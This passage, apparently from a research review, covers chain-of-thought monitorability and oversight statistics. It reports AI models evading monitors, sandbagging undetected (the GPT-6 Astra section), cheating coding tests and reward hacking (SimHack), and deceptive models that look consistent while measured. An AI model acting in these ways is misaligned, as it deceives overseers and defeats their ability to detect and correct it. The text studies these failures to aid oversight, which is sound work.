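Allowing longer responses during training had a smaller effect in the same direction. Raising the limit from 4,096 tokens to 8,192 lowered average g-mean² from 0.36 to 0.29, although performance improved slightly. The researchers suspect that a tight limit discourages rambling. But rewarding a model for brevity can make its reasoning harder to monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to solve problems with shorter reasoning.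 A judge model then rated how completely and clearly the reasoning led to the answer. On graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. This experiment used a much larger model and a different measure. The difference in measure matters because short reasoning can mention a hint and still leave out steps that an overseer needs.

### Reward noise has not been isolated

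None of these studies varies reward noise alone and then measures monitorability. Xiong and colleagues changed the questions, their difficulty and the length limit, any of which can also change how often the verifier makes mistakes. For example, a unit test for a program and a check on a word limit probably have different error rates.

Following the method that Rad and colleagues used on Python problems, an experimenter could train copies of one model on the same questions, flip a chosen share of the rewards at random, and measure g-mean² along with accuracy. The noise should slow learning and so delay any narrowing that depends on finding correct answers. But GRPO's clipping can make common tokens more common even when rewards are random, as in the experiments with coin-toss rewards. If models trained on random rewards also became easier to monitor, learning to solve the problems would not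 be necessary for that improvement, and narrowing would look like the cause. Comparing the copies at equal accuracy as well as after equal numbers of steps would help separate the effect of noise from that of slower learning.

### Training models to be easier to monitor

Monitorability depends heavily on the training data, so researchers have begun to train for it. Rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor can make its reasoning less informative. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues therefore propose a reward that doesn't involve a monitor and is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

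Let $Y$ be the property that an overseer wants to detect, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and let $X$ be the prompt and $Z$ the reasoning. The paper compares the best possible monitor that reads the reasoning with the best possible one that sees only the prompt. It proves that the first is more accurate by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

where $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ is the information that the reasoning adds about $Y$. If that is 0.02, reading the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. A real monitor may gain less, because it may misunderstand the reasoning or misjudge what counts as cheating.

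Developers can't know in advance every property they will want to detect, so the training reward uses the information that the reasoning carries about the answer itself. For answer $o_i$ with reasoning $z_i$ in a group of $n$ attempts, it is

$$r_i = \log \pi(o_i\mid x,z_i) - \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\Big)$$

divided by the length of the answer. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the reasoning from three other attempts. The average is 0.3, and the reward before dividing is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reasoning would reveal nothing about it and the reward would be 0.

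This reward is in tension with the idea that narrowing is good for monitorability. If a model gives the same answer to a prompt every time, the prompt alone predicts the answer. The reasoning then adds no information, and the reward is 0 even if the reasoning openly discusses a hint. More generally, the entropy of the answers limits how much information the reasoning can add, so narrower answers lower that limit. This reward can disagree with g-mean² because it compares attempts at a single prompt, while g-mean² compares attempts with and without a hint.

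In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues used the reward to repair models whose reasoning had become less informative. They limited how far the answers that follow a given piece of reasoning can change, which discourages a model from giving its words private meanings. For the model trained to be brief, this recovered 56% of the lost score on the science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost score.

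They also started from a small coding model that they had deliberately trained to pass two visible tests while evading a monitor. They used a hidden test to check which programs really worked.

| Model | Programs that cheat | Programs that pass every test | Cheating programs flagged | Other programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
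| Information reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

By these averages, about three quarters of the programs flagged with the limit would really be cheating, compared with only about a quarter without it, because the version without the limit cheats less often and triggers many more false alarms. That version still scores higher, at 0.44 to 0.36, when the true-positive rate is multiplied by the true-negative rate, but this product leaves out how common cheating is, which an overseer with limited time has to consider. Even the repaired model with the limit cheats without being caught in about one program in six.

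Fu and colleagues instead train models to describe how a hint influenced them. They built pairs of prompts, one with and one without added evidence, a suggested answer, or pressure to underperform or deceive. In their simplest method, a copy of the model gets private guidance that encourages it to explain how it used or rejected the added material. The model then learns to produce similar reasoning without the guidance. Their other two methods use rewards from judge models and feedback from a guided copy on the model's own attempts.

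All three methods generally raised monitorability across 12 tasks, measured with several monitors and with both the upper and lower bounds. But on logic problems with suggested answers, one method raised Qwen3.5-4B's upper-bound score by 12.5 points and reduced its lower-bound score by 6.2 points. An evaluation that used only the standard score would have shown just the improvement.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

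The early gains in small models have not carried over to the largest ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, the company's new flagship, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text.

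OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But monitorability also decreased in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Shorter outputs don't seem to explain the decrease, because the card describes lower monitorability at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

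The safety overview doesn't give a cause for the decline or connect it to the variety of the training data or to noisy rewards. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026) describes concern about looped Transformers, a design that reuses the same layers and can do more of its computation before producing any text. The experts it cites were mainly worried that other companies would take the technique further, and did not necessarily blame it for Astra's results.

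*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a later OpenAI paper, examines several possible causes using two indirect measures, how well a model solves problems without written reasoning and how well it can control its reasoning on request. Better text prediction before reinforcement learning and some architecture changes improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over their reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

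This doesn't contradict Xiong and colleagues' results, since a model can mention a planted hint more often and also be better at leaving one out when told to. Their longest runs lasted 1,200 steps on models with at most 4 billion parameters, and the researchers did not measure how well the models could control their reasoning. OpenAI reported that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

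## What an overseer can conclude from runs that differ

An overseer who reads a model's reasoning or watches its actions sees only a limited sample of runs, and another sample could support a different conclusion. A "run" can be a *training run*, which produces a model, or an *attempt*, which is one try at a task by a finished model. The arithmetic is the same for both, but a thousand attempts by one model are evidence about only one training run.

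### How many runs it takes

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether two groups of runs differ, such as models trained with and without a new safeguard. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

runs, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the results within a group. The difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$, and it counts as significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in total. Solving $d = 2.8\,s\sqrt{2/n}$ for $n$ gives the formula. If scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, detecting a difference of 4 points takes 16 runs per group. If the standard deviation doubles to 8 points, the cost quadruples to 64 runs.

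If a model does something in 1% of its attempts, the chance of never seeing it in $n$ attempts is $0.99^n$, which first falls below 5% at 299 attempts. For a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of attempts, this takes 2,995 attempts. Both figures assume that the overseer recognises the behaviour every time. In Anwar and colleagues' coding experiment, the monitor flagged only about 37% of the cheating programs from the model repaired with the limit. At that rate, an overseer would need about 800 attempts for a 95% chance of catching a 1% behaviour at least once.

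An imperfect verifier also shrinks the differences an overseer is looking for. The share of answers that pass equals the false-positive rate plus $J$ times the accuracy. If the verifier passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones, $J$ is 0.7, and a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% raises the pass rate only from 45% to 52%. A single pass-or-fail attempt has a standard deviation of about 0.5 here, so detecting the gain takes about 400 attempts per model with a perfect verifier and about 816 with this one.

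More attempts help only if the verifier's error rates are the same for both models. If the second model's accuracy falls to 45% but it has learned to write wrong answers that pass 40% of the time, its pass rate rises to 58%. The overseer would then conclude that the worse model is better, and a larger sample would only make that conclusion look more certain.

### Identical training that produced different models

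On the walking task that Bjorck and colleagues studied in 2021, ten identically trained agents had an average score of 769 with a standard deviation of 350. By the formula, detecting an improvement of 100 would take about 196 training runs per group. Cutting the standard deviation to a third, roughly what the researchers' fixes achieved, reduces that number by a factor of nine. The researchers also ruled out the possibility that scores varied because the task was too sensitive to small errors in the agent's actions. When they replaced a growing share of a trained agent's actions with random ones, its score fell only gradually.

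Language models can vary in the same way. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and spent weeks trying to improve their scores with new training data. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed:

| Measure | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
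| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of the reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 7.7-point spread was larger than every effect of data or training method that the researchers were trying to explain. The largest of those effects was 6.3 points. Given a standard deviation of 4.4 points, they calculated that confirming it with 90% power would take about 11 training runs per group. Confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40, and they didn't have the budget for either.

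A longer test would not have solved the problem. If models' scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a 1,000-question test adds a sampling error of 1.4 points, the combined standard deviation is 4.2 points, and unlimited questions would only reduce it to 4. The figure of 4.4 points is also rough because it comes from three runs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 2.3 to 28 points.

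Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs used supervised fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning can produce a similar spread. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared a reward for accuracy with one for faithful reasoning, training three models with each. It judged how faithful each model's reasoning was by measuring a "dependence gap" in its behaviour. With the accuracy reward, the gap was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even its sign depended on the seed. With the faithfulness reward, it was +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages differ by 0.056, but with this much variation, detecting such a difference reliably would take about 23 training runs per reward. Each of the six results was still statistically significant by itself, because that test covered only the variation within one trained model.

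Other set-ups are much steadier. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on programming problems with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 to 0.5 points in the runs it reports for models with 32 billion parameters, and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion. Detecting a difference of 2 points takes four runs per group when the standard deviation is 1 point, and 77 when it is 4.4 points. *PolyPythias* (2025) examined 50 pre-training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes, and found that most developed very similarly, with a few outliers.

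Results from the same method can vary more on some tasks than on others. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports variances that correspond to standard deviations from about 0.3 points on one language task to 4.3 on another. An overseer therefore can't take the amount of variation from someone else's experiment and has to repeat at least some training runs to measure it.

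Many safety evaluations don't repeat training with different seeds, because training is expensive. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. It covered eight models and thirteen datasets, but trained each of the 104 combinations only once. As the paper acknowledges, its error bars don't include variation between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts a single seed for a quantity averaged over many prompts within one model, but not for a two-point accuracy gain from training or a claim that a method is stable.

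### Why an audit may not hold after retraining

An audit can remain valid for the audited model as long as the model's parameters and conditions of use stay the same. Retraining produces a new model, which may differ from the audited one even if the set-up is unchanged. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) shows how much this can matter for reward hacking, using 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one version, the policy could earn the full reward by writing its own test function. In the other, it could hard-code the answers to the example tests in the prompt.

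The researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts cheated. This step varied between runs with the same model, data and settings. An overseer who checked at a fixed step might therefore find little cheating in one run and mostly cheating in the next. The starting model's rate of cheating didn't reliably predict the onset either, because some models that cheated more often at first took longer to reach it.

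To see how well repeated runs predict the onset of hacking, Deng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model ten times with each of eight training recipes. The median onset in five runs missed the median in the other five by 23.5% on average. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model missed by 11.3%. The simulator may have done better partly because it could generate 100 runs for each recipe, while a median of five runs is noisy. The simulator had to learn from the same pool of problems, so this result doesn't show that it could predict hacking in an unfamiliar environment.

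The earlier calculation for rare behaviour also applies to whole training runs. If one training run in ten produces a model that cheats, an overseer has to audit 29 separately trained models for a 95% chance of finding one. After ten clean audits, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the same confidence level, and after one clean audit it could be as high as 95%.

Some properties of a trained model are more predictable than others. All three Greek models reasoned in Greek, although one was much worse at logic. Lange and Sprekeler's networks split between two strategies only where both earned nearly the same reward. Retraining is presumably most likely to change behaviour that the reward barely affects, which often includes the behaviour an overseer cares about. If honest and dishonest solutions earn the same reward, chance may determine which one the model learns.

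### Splitting error into bias and variance

A single trained model can also fail in different ways from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error comes from this inconsistency. They split the error on each question into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

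An answer to a multiple-choice question can be written as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. The split then uses squared distances between these lists. The table applies this to three imaginary models that are each right 40% of the time on four-option questions.

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same for a given question, and right on 40% of questions | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |
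| On each question, the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| On each question, the right answer 40% of the time and each wrong answer 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |

An accuracy score would not distinguish these models, but a vote among many of each model's attempts would. The vote would almost always select the right answer for the third model and the wrong one for the second, while the first model's accuracy would stay at 40%.

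Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), real software problems (SWE-bench) and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether a model would accept being shut down. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they varied the prompt across ten sets of worked examples and sampled three answers for each set. For software, they compared which unit tests each of 30 attempts passed. Their main results for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic version of the split, but the squared version gave similar patterns.

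These results measure randomness at test time, because the researchers kept each model fixed and varied only the prompt examples and the sampling of its answers. The study therefore does not show that variance in training causes inconsistent errors, and it doesn't measure differences between training runs. If one seed produced a model that always gave the wrong answer B and another produced a model that always gave the wrong answer C, each model would have an error-incoherence of 0 even though retraining changed the behaviour. To test for that effect of training variance on errors, an experimenter could train copies of a model with different amounts of reward noise and compare their error-incoherence at equal accuracy.

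### Longer reasoning, larger models and averaged answers

The most consistent finding by Hägele and colleagues is that models had higher error-incoherence on questions they reasoned about for longer. On software problems, error-incoherence also rose with the number of actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer-than-usual reasoning were considerably less consistent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, slightly reducing error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

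The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent ones on the hardest, though the researchers call the second trend noisy. They also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so inconsistency made up more of the remaining error. The networks always chose the most probable next token, so the variation came from the different starting points, not random sampling.

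Averaging several answers divided the variance by the number of answers and left bias unchanged. The researchers showed this with o4-mini on the science questions, using 320 answers per question and averaging up to 32 at a time. For the third model in the table, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.18 and the error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.27. An agent's actions in the world often can't be averaged this way, because the agent can't undo its first attempt.

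### What the result implies about misalignment

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the measurements don't support this. Hägele and colleagues originally used the word "incoherence", which suggests a confused agent, for the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model that almost never fails could still score close to 1, and RobertM sees no reason to find such a score reassuring.

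One of the researchers accepted the criticism of the word "incoherence" and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researchers now call the measure error-incoherence, though the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* in the conference listing still uses the old term. Another researcher, commenting on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, apologised for overstatements in the blog post that accompanied the paper but defended the paper itself. This researcher argued that a high share of error from variance is good news even for a very capable model, because any unintended goal it pursued would change from one attempt to the next.

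High error-incoherence doesn't show that a model's failures differ from one another. Suppose a model chooses the right option in 99% of its attempts and the same harmful option in the other 1%. Its squared bias is 0.0002 and its variance is 0.0198, so its error-incoherence is 0.99, even though all its failures are identical. A model that deliberately sabotages one task in a hundred would therefore score much like one that makes an occasional random slip. To tell them apart, an overseer has to examine whether the failures serve the same end.

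The two sides also disagree about deceptive models, which behave well until they have an opportunity to do otherwise. The researcher replies that their failures count as bias, because such a model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody intended. RobertM answers that the model could look inconsistent and friendly for as long as anyone is measuring it. This objection seems right, since a test would reveal the bias only in the situations it includes. A commenter adds that randomness can be part of a good strategy, as it is in many games. A capable agent could pursue one goal by varying its methods, and a measure that compares methods would count this as variance.

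RobertM argues that in most experiments, larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' errors, or about equally consistent. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. The researcher replied that incoherence clearly rises with size in two of the paper's three main comparisons. But one of these is the experiment with small networks, and the other is a survey in which people ranked models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence and coherence. The evidence from language models is mixed, and Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship as inconsistent in their revised blog post.

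Even the finding about length has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a short argument may justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can make more of them plausible. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. An overseer could still use the correlation to decide which answers to check, but could infer little from it about how models pursue goals.

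In a partial defence, David Johnston argues that the results bear on an influential idea about misalignment, that a model's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its intended goal does. If so, a model should fail competently and consistently, as Langosco and colleagues' agent did when it ran past the coin. Inconsistent failures are some evidence against the idea, though Johnston considers the evidence extremely weak. His assessment seems fair for tasks where the target is clear and the training reward matched it. But Hägele and colleagues worry that bias will come to dominate where the reward is wrong, and the policies that learned to output only "Thought Process:" for a faulty judge were already failing consistently.

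### When to repeat a test and when to change it

Inconsistent failures are hard for an overseer to predict and reproduce. A developer who reruns a failed task may see it succeed and conclude that the fault is fixed. Even a low failure rate is a concern when a model is widely used, because an action with a 1% chance of happening on each attempt is almost certain to happen at least once in 1,000 attempts. But repeated sampling can expose this kind of failure. If a model gives a dangerous answer a fifth of the time, 14 attempts give the overseer a 95% chance of seeing it. Disagreement between attempts can also alert the overseer before anyone knows which answer is right.

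A consistent failure is easy to reproduce, but repetition doesn't make it easier to notice. The mouse that always runs to the corner reaches the cheese as long as the cheese is there, and a hundred more attempts in the same maze would look equally good. To detect the failure, the overseer has to change the situation, for example by moving the cheese, or check the result against an independent standard.

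An overseer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between repeating prompts and trying new ones. Suppose the budget is 300 attempts, and a model fails every time on 1% of prompts but never on the rest. Trying 300 different prompts once each gives a 95% chance of finding a failure, while 30 prompts tried ten times each give a 26% chance. If the model instead fails at random in 1% of attempts on every prompt, both plans have the same 95% chance. So new prompts are better for finding an unknown failure, while repetition is better for measuring how often a known one occurs.
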